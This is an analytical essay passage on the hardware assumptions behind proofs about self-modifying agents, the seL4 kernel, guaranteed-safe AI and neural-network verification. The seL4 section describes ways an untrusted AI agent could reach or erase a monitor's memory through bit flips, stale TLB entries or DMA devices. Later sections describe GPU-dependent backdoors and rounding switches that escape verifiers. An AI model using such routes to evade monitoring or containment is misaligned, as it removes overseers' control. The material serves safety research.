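A hardware fault can also introduce a contradiction into the Gödel machine's proofs, because the machine has an instruction that reads part of its own memory and adds the result to the current proof as a theorem. Schmidhuber justifies this on the grounds that the computation so far has already shown the statement to be true. Suppose three unimportant bits of memory start as 010 and no instruction ever writes to them. The hardware axioms then imply that they are still 010 at step 5,000. If a particle has flipped the last bit, the machine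 reads 011 and can add that as a theorem too. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could then prove that an arbitrary replacement program is an improvement. The derivation takes only a few lines, so a searcher that favours short proof-writing programs might well find it, and the whole program could lose its protection.

Other safeguards in the design also rely on correct hardware. Schmidhuber writes that the instructions for building proofs make it impossible to insert an incorrect theorem, and that the machine can start a replacement program only through the instruction that checks for a finished proof. Both claims cover only what the machine does through its instructions. A bit flip in the memory that holds the proof changes a theorem without using any instruction, and a corrupted pointer could send execution into the replacement program without passing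 the check.

Schmidhuber discusses unreliable hardware in a short passage near the end. He writes that any physical hardware is error-prone and that a realistic Gödel machine should take this into account. The axioms would give probabilities for what the hardware does next, and theorems would hold only with some probability. He calls the extension straightforward and says it helps with consistency. If the machine had proved only that the three bits would very probably still be 010, reading 011 would be surprising but would not contradict the proof.

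I am less sure that the extension is straightforward. The machine would need an upper limit on the probability of a fault, which the measured rates don't supply. The same error-prone hardware would also check the probabilistic proofs. The problem grows if the machine replaces its hardware as well as its software. Schmidhuber suggests that a Gödel machine with a lifetime of 100 years might spend ten of them building a faster computer. It would then need axioms about a processor that nobody has built or tested. A1 is in the same position when it examines the design of A0.

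### When the environment computes the agent

The Gödel machine still has a boundary between itself and its environment. The environment can change the machine's input, but the program and memory change only according to F. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the boundary. Their agent is a string of bits inside the environment. The environment computes what the bits do and can also alter or erase them.

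Orseau and Ring define the best agent as the best string to start with:

π* = the π of at most l bits that maximises V(π),

where V(π) is the expected utility of everything that happens after someone places π in the environment. The limit l stands for the space available. Time needs no separate limit, because the world carries on while the program is running.

Faithful execution is no longer a premise here. If the environment sometimes flips bits, V(π) already includes the consequences. A program that keeps checked copies of its goal will score higher than one that can lose its goal to a single flipped bit, provided the copies don't take up too much space or time. I find this the most realistic of the three descriptions, since real computers are part of the world and obey its physics. But it only defines the best program, and doesn't provide a way to find one or to prove that a given program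 is safe. Calculating V would require a probability for every way the environment might treat the program, including every kind of fault, so the uncertainty about hardware remains in that distribution.

### A billion modifications

Why would anyone want proofs for self-modification in the first place, if the hardware is uncertain anyway? Yudkowsky says that the aim is not a feeling of absolute safety. It is to avoid a "conditionally independent" chance of catastrophe at each modification, meaning a separate risk that remains each time even if the overall design is sound. Such risks accumulate. If each modification fails with probability e, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in N modifications is

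1 − (1 − e)^N.

For a billion modifications (N = 10^9), this gives:

| Chance of failure per modification | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10^-6 | almost 100% |
| 10^-9 | 63% |
| 10^-12 | 0.1% |
| 10^-15 | 0.0001% |

Testing is a poor way to approve modifications that could be catastrophic. If a new version passes n independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 10^-12 would take about three trillion tests of every version.

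Yudkowsky argues that the risk of error doesn't grow with the number of proofs, because proofs are as strong as their axioms. If the axioms are true, so is every theorem. This is right about the axioms of arithmetic, because they are either consistent or not, and using them repeatedly doesn't make them more likely to be inconsistent.

I think the hardware axiom is the weakest point in the case for proofs. Schmidhuber's axiom about the pointer begins with "for every time t", so this single premise is true only if the pointer behaves correctly at every step while the machine runs. If each step has its own small chance of a fault, the probability that the axiom is true falls with every step, by the same formula as before, and the axiom reintroduces the risk that the proofs were meant to remove.

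The risk of a hardware error depends on the machine. A processor that met IBM's target of 114 FIT would have about a 3 × 10^-11 chance of making a silent error in any given second. If checking each modification took one second, a billion modifications would carry a 3% chance of at least one silent error. At the average rate that AEGIS found on ByteDance's GPUs, the chance would be 14%. Most of these errors would do no harm, so the chance of losing the goal would be much lower. Still, 3% is far from the negligible risk that the word "proof" suggests, and if each check took an hour, at least one error would be practically certain.

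These figures treat faults as independent, and many are not. Suppose that one processor in a thousand is defective and that a defective one spoils one modification in a million. The average chance of failure per modification is then 10^-9, and the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in a billion modifications. But an agent that stays on one processor faces a risk of only 0.1%, because failure is almost certain if that processor is defective and doesn't occur otherwise. The formula is more accurate for an agent that spreads over many processors or keeps moving to new ones.

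Another objection some readers raised to the accumulation argument is that a later, more capable version of the agent may find and repair an early mistake. This seems right for many mistakes. The agent has every reason to fix a fault that makes a subroutine slower or less accurate. The objection is weaker if the mistake is in the part of the program that judges modifications, because the agent would then use the faulty part to look for the fault. It's weakest if a bit flip changes the stored goal. Tiling preserves whatever goal is in memory, so an agent with a working proof checker would go on proving, correctly, that its successors will pursue the wrong goal.

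Jonah Sinick pointed out in the comments that the risk need not be the same for every modification. If the first modification fails with probability 0.01, the next with 0.001, the next with 0.0001 and so on, the total risk stays below 2% however many modifications there are. Another reader asked what would make the risks fall like that. A more capable agent might well write better programs, which would reduce the risk from software but not the risk from hardware. To reduce the hardware risk, the agent would have to find better processors or run more repeated checks as it went along.

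Jacob Steinhardt suggested using martingales, a tool from probability theory, and Fallenstein explained how this might work. Let X(t) be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well things stand at time t, with 0 meaning an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose that X never falls on average, so every risk of a loss comes with a large enough chance of a gain. Since X can't exceed 1, its average can't be larger than the probability that it is above 0. The probability of having avoided catastrophe therefore never drops below X's starting value, so if X starts at 0.99, the chance of catastrophe never exceeds 1%.

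Fallenstein thought this was mostly a restatement of the problem. Steinhardt replied that a restatement can be valuable if it suggests new approaches, such as letting an agent take a risk only when it expects to learn something that reduces later risks. For hardware, though, Fallenstein seems right to me. If every step carries the same independent chance of an irreversible fault, the probability of survival shrinks towards zero, and no measure X can satisfy the condition forever. Meeting it first requires making the faults rarer over time or reversible.

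### The request for 10^-100

In the same comments, one reader doubted that testing was as weak as Yudkowsky claimed. The reader wrote that many statistical methods give what are essentially proofs, with conclusions such as "the probability of a failure existing is at most 10^-100". Yudkowsky asked how any method could show this for a general problem without trying 10^100 examples. Even then, the guarantee would be only as good as one's belief that the tests came from exactly the same distribution as the situations the system would face in the world.

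The reader correctly answered that it depends on the guarantee, and that far fewer samples are enough to show, with that much confidence, that two averages differ by at most 0.01. For quantities between 0 and 1, about 1.2 million independent samples are enough to estimate an average to within 0.01, with a 10^-100 chance of a larger error. But an estimate with a margin of 0.01 can't distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails once in a thousand modifications, so the two seem to have been talking about different numbers.

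The reader also remarked that a problem with no structure can't be solved by proof either, and that any structure strong enough for a proof might also support a statistical method. Yudkowsky would accept statistical techniques, and "not be picky about the source", if they could give a conditionally independent failure probability of 10^-100 per modification from true assumptions. He expected the true assumptions to be hard to get. The only approach he could see was to reason about transistors that each have a low probability of failure, and to prove that the whole program still works if any one instruction goes wrong.

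Another commenter objected that even a deterministic theorem prover, on current hardware, fails with a probability far above 10^-100. The IBM figure supports this, since it implies that a one-second check on such a processor goes silently wrong with a probability of more than 10^-11.

Code that survives any single error, as Yudkowsky suggests, would make failure much less likely, but the probability would still be far above 10^-100. If errors are independent and the chance of one in a given second is 3 × 10^-11, the chance of two or more in the same second is about half the square of that, or 5 × 10^-22. To reach 10^-100, the program would have to survive any eight errors in the same second.

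However, a billion modifications don't require a failure probability as low as 10^-100. A probability of 10^-12 per modification would keep the total at 0.1%, and 5 × 10^-22 is far below 10^-12. If hardware errors were independent, a program that provably survived any single error would be safe enough for Yudkowsky's purpose. This estimate fails for a processor like core 59, which makes the same error each time it repeats a calculation, so two errors in one second are about as likely as one.

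## What do formally verified guarantees assume about the machine?

Tiling agents and Gödel machines exist only in theory, but programmers have also proved theorems about working software. One example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the program that divides a computer's memory and processor time among other programs and stops them from interfering with one another. The seL4 project has published a detailed list of what its proofs assume about the machine.

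An AI developer might use such a kernel to separate an AI agent that nobody fully trusts from a monitor on the same computer, which records the agent's actions and can shut it down. The monitor is useful only if the agent can't change the monitor's memory. The seL4 proofs show that it can't, under certain conditions.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

The seL4 project describes its proofs as a chain. One proof shows that the kernel's C code follows its specification exactly, and another that the machine code does what the C code does. The security proofs show that a kernel with this specification stops programs from changing data without permission (integrity), blocking each other's access to resources (availability) or obtaining each other's secrets (confidentiality). Some versions of the kernel have only some of these proofs.

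The monitor depends mainly on integrity. If nobody gives the agent write access to the monitor's memory, no sequence of instructions the agent runs can change that memory. Testing could never show this, because there are too many sequences to try.

Since the project completed the proof of the C code in 2009, more than 15 years of tests and use have revealed no functional defect in the kernel's verified code, now about 10,000 lines. The developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the parts that rest on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. So the proofs seem to work where they apply, and the remaining mistakes are in what they leave out. But this record covers mistakes in code, and is little evidence of how often a faulty chip has broken the kernel's isolation.

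### What one false assumption would do

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions. Most of them concern the hardware or the code that manages it, and a single violation could be enough to expose the monitor.

The proof assumes that the kernel's assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct. This code mainly handles entering and leaving the kernel. When the agent asks the kernel for a service, the processor switches to a privileged mode in which it can change any memory, and it must switch back before the agent continues. If a mistake in the assembly code left the processor in privileged mode, the agent would control the whole computer.

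The proof also assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions, such as its temperature range. The kernel keeps tables that record which parts of memory each program may read or write. One bit flip in a table could make a read-only page writable, or map one of the agent's addresses to the monitor's memory. The error would persist until the kernel rewrote the entry. The agent could then erase the monitor's records, even though the kernel's code would still be correct.

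Looking up entries in these tables is slow, so the processor keeps copies of recent ones in a small store called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). Suppose the kernel takes a page of memory from the agent and gives it to the monitor. The kernel must delete the old entry from the TLB, or the processor will go on letting the agent write to that page. The proof assumes that the code managing the TLB and the caches does this correctly. If it doesn't, the agent keeps access that it has lost in the proof's model, even though the processor is working as designed.

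About 1,200 lines of boot code prepare the kernel before the proof applies. The proof shows that every kernel operation leads from one consistent state to another, so it assumes the boot code leaves the kernel in a consistent state. If the boot code gave the agent access to the kernel's memory, the kernel could run exactly as specified and never be secure.

The assumption about direct memory access (DMA) may be the hardest for AI systems to meet. DMA lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor, so the kernel's tables do not restrict the device. The proof therefore assumes that DMA devices are absent or don't misbehave, and the developers write that someone must verify the drivers that control them. GPUs use DMA, so if the agent runs on a GPU in the same computer as the monitor, the monitor's safety depends on the GPU and its driver, which is usually far larger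 than seL4. Extra hardware can limit which memory a device reaches, but the monitor's safety then depends on that hardware too.

The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak, but the developers acknowledge that it doesn't. The model leaves out timing, for example, so two agents might signal to each other by varying how long their work takes.

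A hardware model can also omit something nobody has thought of. Murray and van Oorschot describe a proof, finished in 2012, that the seL4 kernel prevents unwanted flows of information. The researchers warned that the proof might still hold if the kernel failed to clear a register that it never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found a similar case. ARM processors keep a marker that helps programs coordinate their use of shared memory, and seL4 did not clear it when switching between programs, so one program could have used it to signal to another. The proof's model didn't contain the marker because the kernel never used it.

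### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base of a security or safety claim is everything that must work correctly for the claim to hold. Verification shrinks it. Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's developers, wrote in 2009 that the proof took 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation".

The trusted base depends on which form of the program the proof covers. A proof about source code leaves the compiler in the base, while one about machine code doesn't depend on the compiler but requires a formal description of what each instruction does. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues that this is a good trade because the model of the machine is smaller and one model serves every programming language.

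The base also includes the logic, the specification and the program that checks the proofs, as the Ethereum Foundation explains in its account of a project that uses the proof checker Lean. Lean translates a readable statement into a simpler internal language before checking it. The Foundation adds that a bug in the translation wouldn't let anyone prove a contradiction, but Lean might then accept a valid proof of something other than the intended statement.

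These parts can have bugs too. The blog kirancodes.me describes a memory error in Lean's runtime, the low-level code on which Lean programs run. The error was found in tests of a file-compression program. The program had proofs for compressing and decompressing data, but none for its code that reads archive headers, which also had a bug.

A hardware fault could also make the checker accept an invalid proof, but this is much easier to deal with than a fault in the running system. A proof is a fixed text, so people can check it again on another kind of processor with different software before they rely on it. seL4's proof assistant supports such external checks. A fault in the running kernel may do its damage before anyone can check again.

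With AI, the verified part can be far larger than the trusted part. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof that depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of ARM machine code.

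Such line counts leave out the processor itself. The trusted lines describe how an ARM processor should behave, and someone still has to establish that a given chip behaves that way. ARM's manual also leaves some results unspecified, calling them "UNKNOWN" and allowing them to change from moment to moment. Murray and van Oorschot examined a formal model that represents every such result by one fixed value. In that model, one could almost certainly prove that an instruction always returns the same UNKNOWN value, which is false of real processors. They think this mismatch probably doesn't affect the isolation theorems that researchers proved with the model, but finding it required studying about 7,000 lines of definitions.

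### Why proofs are brittle

A theorem with ten assumptions shows that the agent can't change the monitor's memory if all ten are true. If any one is false, the theorem implies nothing about the real system. Even if each assumption were 99% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all ten were true would be only about 90%.

For this reason, Murray and van Oorschot call proof an especially brittle form of assurance. Their example is seL4's information-flow theorem, which assumes that device interrupts (signals from devices that need attention) are switched off. If a user cares only about isolating memory and leaves interrupts on, the kernel may isolate memory just as well, but the theorem no longer provides any evidence of this. A more useful theorem could probably be proved, but as of their 2018 paper nobody had done so.

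A user can switch interrupts off, but Murray and van Oorschot class correct hardware as a "domain hypothesis", a fact about the world that the system's designers assume but can't control. They expect a proof to keep some of its value when one of its many assumptions fails, but know of no way to measure how much.

Different theorems use different assumptions. seL4's integrity proof doesn't use the assumption about information leaks, so the monitor's memory is still protected even though that assumption is known to fail. But every theorem about the running kernel assumes that the hardware works correctly. A bit flip in an empty page of memory violates that assumption, even though it does no harm. To get a guarantee that still holds after such a flip, someone would have to prove the theorem from a weaker assumption, such as that there are no errors in the processor, the kernel's memory or the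 monitor's memory.

### How far down a proof can go

Researchers have also replaced part of the hardware assumption with a proof. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019), Andreas Lööw, Ramana Kumar and colleagues joined a verified compiler for the programming language CakeML to Silver, a simple processor they designed and verified. Their theorems connect a program's source code to the behaviour of the processor's circuit design, written in the hardware description language Verilog. They ran the resulting system on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

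In *Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021), Andres Erbsen, Samuel Gruetter and colleagues verified a small but realistic device that switches a light in response to network messages. One machine-checked proof covers the application, its drivers, the compiler and a processor that uses the RISC-V instruction set. Proving everything together prevents a common mistake, in which two parts are each correct but their designers made different assumptions about how they connect.

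In both projects, the theorem covers only a description of the circuit. Other tools must translate that description into gates and wires, and a bug in those tools could change the design. Lööw later verified a translation tool for part of Verilog, so proofs can cover some of this step. But the manufactured chip's signals must also settle before each clock tick at the actual voltage and temperature, and only measurement can show that a particular chip does this. Google's mercurial cores had passed the manufacturer's tests and still computed wrong answers.

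Verifying the design of Intel's Pentium processor would have prevented a famous error. In 1994, the processor turned out to give wrong answers to some divisions because entries were missing from a table in its design, so every copy had the error. An attempt to prove that the design divided correctly would have failed and exposed the missing entries. Verifying the design would not have helped with Facebook's core 59, which gave wrong answers when other cores did not.

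A verified design also makes redundancy more effective, because a proof can rule out the design errors that two processors of the same model would share. The remaining faults are mostly defects in individual chips, which two chips are much less likely to share.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from software to the effects of AI systems on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

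For an AI that controls the valves of a water tank, the world model would describe the pumps and the flow of water, and the specification would forbid flooding. The verifier might prove that the chance of a flood is at most one in a billion per year. The AI acts through a computer, so in this framework hardware errors belong in the world model. If the model leaves them out, the proof tacitly assumes that the hardware executes the program faithfully.

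The full bound must also include the chance that the world model is wrong. If the model omits a relevant hardware fault that has a one in a thousand chance of occurring, the bound rises to about one in a thousand, and improving the proof would hardly change it.

*Provably Safe Systems* (Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, 2023) includes hardware in what engineers must prove safe. It proposes "provably compliant hardware", which would operate only in ways that satisfy a formal contract and would sense tampering. A typical tamper-sensing device stores a secret key that it needs to work. If its sensors detect that someone has opened the case or changed the voltage, it erases the key.

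Instead of assuming that nobody tampers with the chip, this assumes that the sensors will detect tampering in time. That is a real improvement against someone with physical access, but it does little about a manufacturing defect like core 59's, because there is no tampering to detect.

Andrew Dickson's main objection to the programme, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the world is only as good as the model that connects the two. He argues that for the most serious threats, nobody has an adequate model or could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Proving a new molecule harmless, for example, would require a far better model of the human body than any that exists. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing expert at Anthropic, similarly objected in online discussions that the programme only moves the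 difficulty into the model of the world.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the guarantees hold relative to a model and were never meant to be absolute. The model can be deliberately conservative and include its own uncertainty, and it needs to cover only the setting in which people use the AI. Omohundro replied to Dickson, roughly, that engineers can choose designs whose physics they understand well instead of trying to prove things about systems as complicated as the human body.

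This largely repeats Fetzer's dispute, but extends it to the outside world as well as the computer. Both sides accept that a proof is about a model, but disagree about how good the model can be. Dickson's objection seems strong for biology and human behaviour, but the replies are more convincing for hardware, because engineers build processors to match a fairly simple description and can test them in large numbers.

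A cautious model can include hardware faults. Suppose two processors must both agree before the tank's valve opens, and the model allows either one, but not both, to fail and produce arbitrary output. A verifier could then prove that one faulty processor can never open the valve by itself. This replaces the assumption that no processor fails with the assumption that at most one does, which is much more likely to be true. A power surge that affects both processors could still make it false.

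### What AI-written proofs assumed in 2026

The verifier advanced more clearly in 2026 than the other parts of the framework. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned these tests into theorems about all inputs up to a certain size.

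*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the theorems cover 239 tests and took a few weeks. Each theorem states that a program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) from the Russian news site OpenNET, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

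The proofs make these assumptions about the compiler and the machine:

- They don't assume that the compiler is correct, because they are about its output. But each proof covers only one compiled program, so a different compiler or setting may produce a program that needs a new proof.
- The processor follows a formal model of the RISC-V instruction set and runs the program as a single thread. Abnormal behaviour of real hardware is outside the model, as OpenNET notes.
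- Linux behaves as the model describes, and the program has a fixed amount of memory.
- Each program is static, meaning that its file already contains all the library code it needs. Most programs load some of that code from separate files when they start.

The assumption about the processor matters even if no chip ever fails. Leip, citing Anthropic's remarks, points out that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load a different standard library, glibc. Their machine code therefore differs from the code in the proofs. They still benefit from any bugs Claude fixed in the source code, but the theorems don't apply to their programs.

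The security firms Zellic and V12 have begun to close this gap. In October 2026, they published a proof about a complete run of a program on an x86 processor with glibc. Glibc complicates the proof by choosing different machine code for different processors, so the proof assumes the exact processor of their test machine. On that processor, glibc's routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and four jumps for the equivalent in the simpler RISC-V set-up. The proof also assumes that nothing outside the program interferes with it, and a bit flip in the program's memory would violate that assumption.

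These projects verify conventional software, not the behaviour of AI models, and proofs about large neural networks are still much harder to produce. The projects can still help with containment, since an agent could use a memory error in an ordinary library to escape its restrictions. But none of them supplies a model of how an AI affects the world, or a chip with the protections that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed.

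Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the projects of 2026 support their view. Claude needed only weeks to prove theorems about 123 libraries, and most users of those libraries run them on machines that the theorems don't describe.

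## Does inspecting stored weights tell us about the model that runs?

An ordinary program's behaviour follows from its code, but a neural network's code is short and does little more than multiply and add. Most of the network's behaviour comes from its weights (also called parameters), which developers store in a file. Researchers can study that file to find out what the model will do.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for some very small networks similar to language models. Each network read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. By studying the weights, the researchers found that a network picks the largest by giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copying the number it attends to most. They used this to prove lower limits on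 accuracy. The 151 networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average, and one kind of proof guaranteed 95.31% on average. That kind of proof took about one four-millionth of the computation needed to run a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs.

The inference from such an analysis to a deployed model goes like this:

1. An analyst studied the file and found that a model with these weights has a certain property.
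2. The same weights are in the memory of the machine that runs the model.
3. From those weights, the machine computes the function that the analyst had in mind.
4. So the deployed model has the property.

Steps 2 and 3 are about the machine, so inspecting the file cannot establish them. A bit flip in memory makes step 2 false. Step 3 can be false even if every weight is correct and every chip works.

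### Why the order of additions matters

Analysts usually treat weights as real numbers, with unlimited digits. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits and a scale. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so just above 2^24 (16,777,216) it can represent only even numbers. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to a number the format can represent.

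Suppose a program adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. The exact answer is 1, but in the 32-bit format the answer depends on the order:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer can't represent 16,777,217 and rounds it down, so the 1 disappears.

Neural networks add up thousands of terms at a time. A GPU splits such a sum into parts, adds up the parts in parallel and then combines the results. How it splits the sum depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests it is processing together. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund et al., 2026) gives an example of a calculation whose exact result is 1, for which Nvidia's A100 GPU returned 0.99999994 and the newer H100 returned 0.99999905.

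Both GPUs carried out their instructions faithfully, but the mathematical description of the calculation doesn't specify the order of addition. More reliable hardware would therefore not remove the difference between their results.

Such differences can grow in a language model because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token influences the ones after it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" and "butter" are almost equally probable, rounding can determine which one the model writes, and that affects the rest of the recipe.

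Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial language models give varying answers even when users set them to always choose the most probable token. msuiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that the company's researchers sent the same request 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. The main cause, according to a passage Willison quotes from the company's post, is that server load keeps changing, which changes how many requests the server processes together.

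How much this matters depends on the property. If a model scores one answer far above the others, it will give that answer on any working machine. If two answers are nearly tied, an analyst can work out which scores higher in exact arithmetic and still be wrong about which one the deployed model gives. Near ties are not very rare in long answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites studies in which a model's accuracy on the same test changed by double-digit percentages from run to run.

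Step 3 can also fail because of an ordinary bug. In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), later confirmed that the company had found several causes. One was a bug in the compiler for TPUs, Google's accelerators, which affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks (InfoQ, 2025). The bug was in the operation that picks out the most probable tokens, not in the model's weights, so inspecting the weights would not have revealed it.

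### Guarantees that rounding can break

Researchers have also built verifiers, programs that analyse a network's weights and try to prove a property for every input in some range. This property is usually robustness, for example that no tiny alteration to a picture will change how the network classifies it.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such a proof can be wrong about the network that runs. They used networks that recognise handwritten digits or small photographs, and a verifier that should find a counterexample whenever one exists. They dimmed each picture until the verifier could barely certify it. In the worst case, the correct class then scored only slightly higher than another, so a rounding error could reverse their order. They tested 64 pictures on five standard ways of doing the network's calculations,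 three on a GPU and two on an ordinary processor. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a slightly altered picture that the network misclassified although the verifier had ruled this out. The method with the largest rounding errors, which engineers use because it is fast, failed in 32 of its 64 cases.

Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a safety margin, by verifying the network for slightly larger changes than it needs to withstand, guarantees nothing. Nobody has proved that the margin exceeds the rounding error, and someone who designs the network can make the error larger.

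Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by computing an interval instead of a single number. They always round its lower end down and its upper end up, so the exact result must lie inside. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if everything it certifies is true of the exact mathematical network, and practically sound if everything it certifies is true of every output the network might produce in deployment. They proved that the interval method can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

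One of their examples is a sum of 512 ones, a very large number ω, and −ω, where ω is so large that adding 1 to it changes nothing after rounding. A machine that adds the terms from left to right gets 512, which is the exact answer, and a verifier that follows this order gets an interval around 512. But a machine that starts with ω loses every 1 to rounding and ends with 0. The verifier's interval contains the exact answer but not the result this machine computes.

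Szász and colleagues used sums like this as hidden switches in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network got 98.11% of the test pictures right in most settings, but only 0.11% in settings that triggered the switch. One version worked on a GPU that processed ten pictures at a time and failed on a GPU that processed one at a time.

They then gave five such networks to eight verifiers. All eight found the easiest of the switches that depended on the order of additions, and four found a harder one. None found the hardest, or the switches that depended on whether the machine used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. The precision switches worked every time, but none of the eight deployment settings the researchers tried triggered the hardest order switch, so it is weaker evidence of a practical danger than the others.

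These networks were deliberately built as traps. In an honestly trained network, rounding will rarely change the network's decision unless the top outputs are nearly tied. These findings therefore matter most, and people most want a proof, when the weights come from someone the analyst doesn't trust or when an opponent can choose the inputs, as in Jia and Rinard's experiment.

Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier, and they think such a verifier would have to make strong assumptions about the machine. If the deployed program always adds in the same known order, with known precision and rounding, a verifier that follows that order exactly will be sound. The proof then covers only that set-up, and changing the GPU or the number of images processed together may require a new one.

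Another approach is to verify the code that will run, as the seL4 developers did for their kernel. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues tested eight general-purpose verification tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of them, a wrong verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The wrong verdicts may be a more serious problem than the missing ones, since people would use such a tool to settle whether a network is safe.

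Some networks use the simple function x/(|x| + 1), which in exact arithmetic never decreases as x grows. Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic, increasing x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. A proof that assumes the function never decreases would therefore not hold for the program, although the decrease here is tiny.

Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the problem by designing networks whose numbers are all multiples of a fixed step. If the step is large enough compared with any possible rounding error, the machine can round the error away and every order of addition gives the same result. Few developers build networks this way, and researchers know less about how to train them to be robust.

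### What *Compact Proofs* assumes about arithmetic

Gross and colleagues discuss rounding openly in an appendix. Their theorem is about networks that calculate with real numbers, but they computed the guaranteed accuracy in floating point, and any network that someone actually runs uses floating point too. To get from their result to the running network, one needs two further numbers:

accuracy of the running network ≥ b − ε − ε′

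Here b is the guaranteed accuracy the computer reported, ε is an upper limit on the rounding error in calculating b, and ε′ is an upper limit on how much the running network's accuracy can differ from the exact network's. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods could provide both limits but leave this to future work.

For their networks, the correction is probably small, because rounding can change an answer only if the two highest scores are almost tied. If, for illustration, this happens on at most one input in 10,000 and ε is negligible, the guarantee falls from 95.31% to 95.30%.

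Safety claims are often absolute, such as the claim that a model will never do a certain thing. A small ε′ doesn't help much with such a claim, because a single near tie among 16.8 million inputs could be the exception. The value of ε′ also depends on the order of additions, and therefore on the machine. The theorems of Szász and colleagues suggest that a limit calculated for one order may not hold for another, so the missing step could be harder than it looks unless the operator fixes the order.

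The formula also assumes that the chip does floating-point arithmetic correctly, because a defective core, such as Facebook's core 59, can make errors far larger than any bound on rounding error.

### Backdoors that depend on the GPU

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model to appear only under a chosen condition. The condition is usually something in the input, such as a small symbol in the corner of a picture. In Möller and colleagues' backdoors, the condition is the kind of GPU that runs the model.

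They used three public image classifiers: ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a Vision Transformer. They ran them on four kinds of Nvidia GPU, and also tested one of these, the A100, in a mode that divides it between several users. For each pair of these platforms, they picked a photograph at random and adjusted the model's weights until the photograph lay almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. They then made further small adjustments until rounding differences caused the two platforms to classify it differently. They repeated this 100 times for each pair, each time with a fresh copy of the model.

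With 32-bit numbers, the attempt had an average success rate of 94% to 100% across the pairs that included a given GPU. The one exception was ResNet-18 on the A100 with and without the sharing mode, because those two platforms computed identical results. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so the change would hardly show in an ordinary accuracy test. Möller and colleagues could also make a single platform disagree with all the others, with success rates between 64% and 99%.

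The effect is narrow, because the attacker has to choose the photographs in advance and the method became ineffective with more than four of them in the same model. But it means that the stored file doesn't establish how the model behaves on the hardware that runs it. An operator who suspects a problem can run the file and the misclassified photograph on a different GPU in the laboratory and see the correct answer. An analyst who knew which photograph to test could notice on any machine that two classes were suspiciously close to a tie, but would have much less to look for without the photograph.

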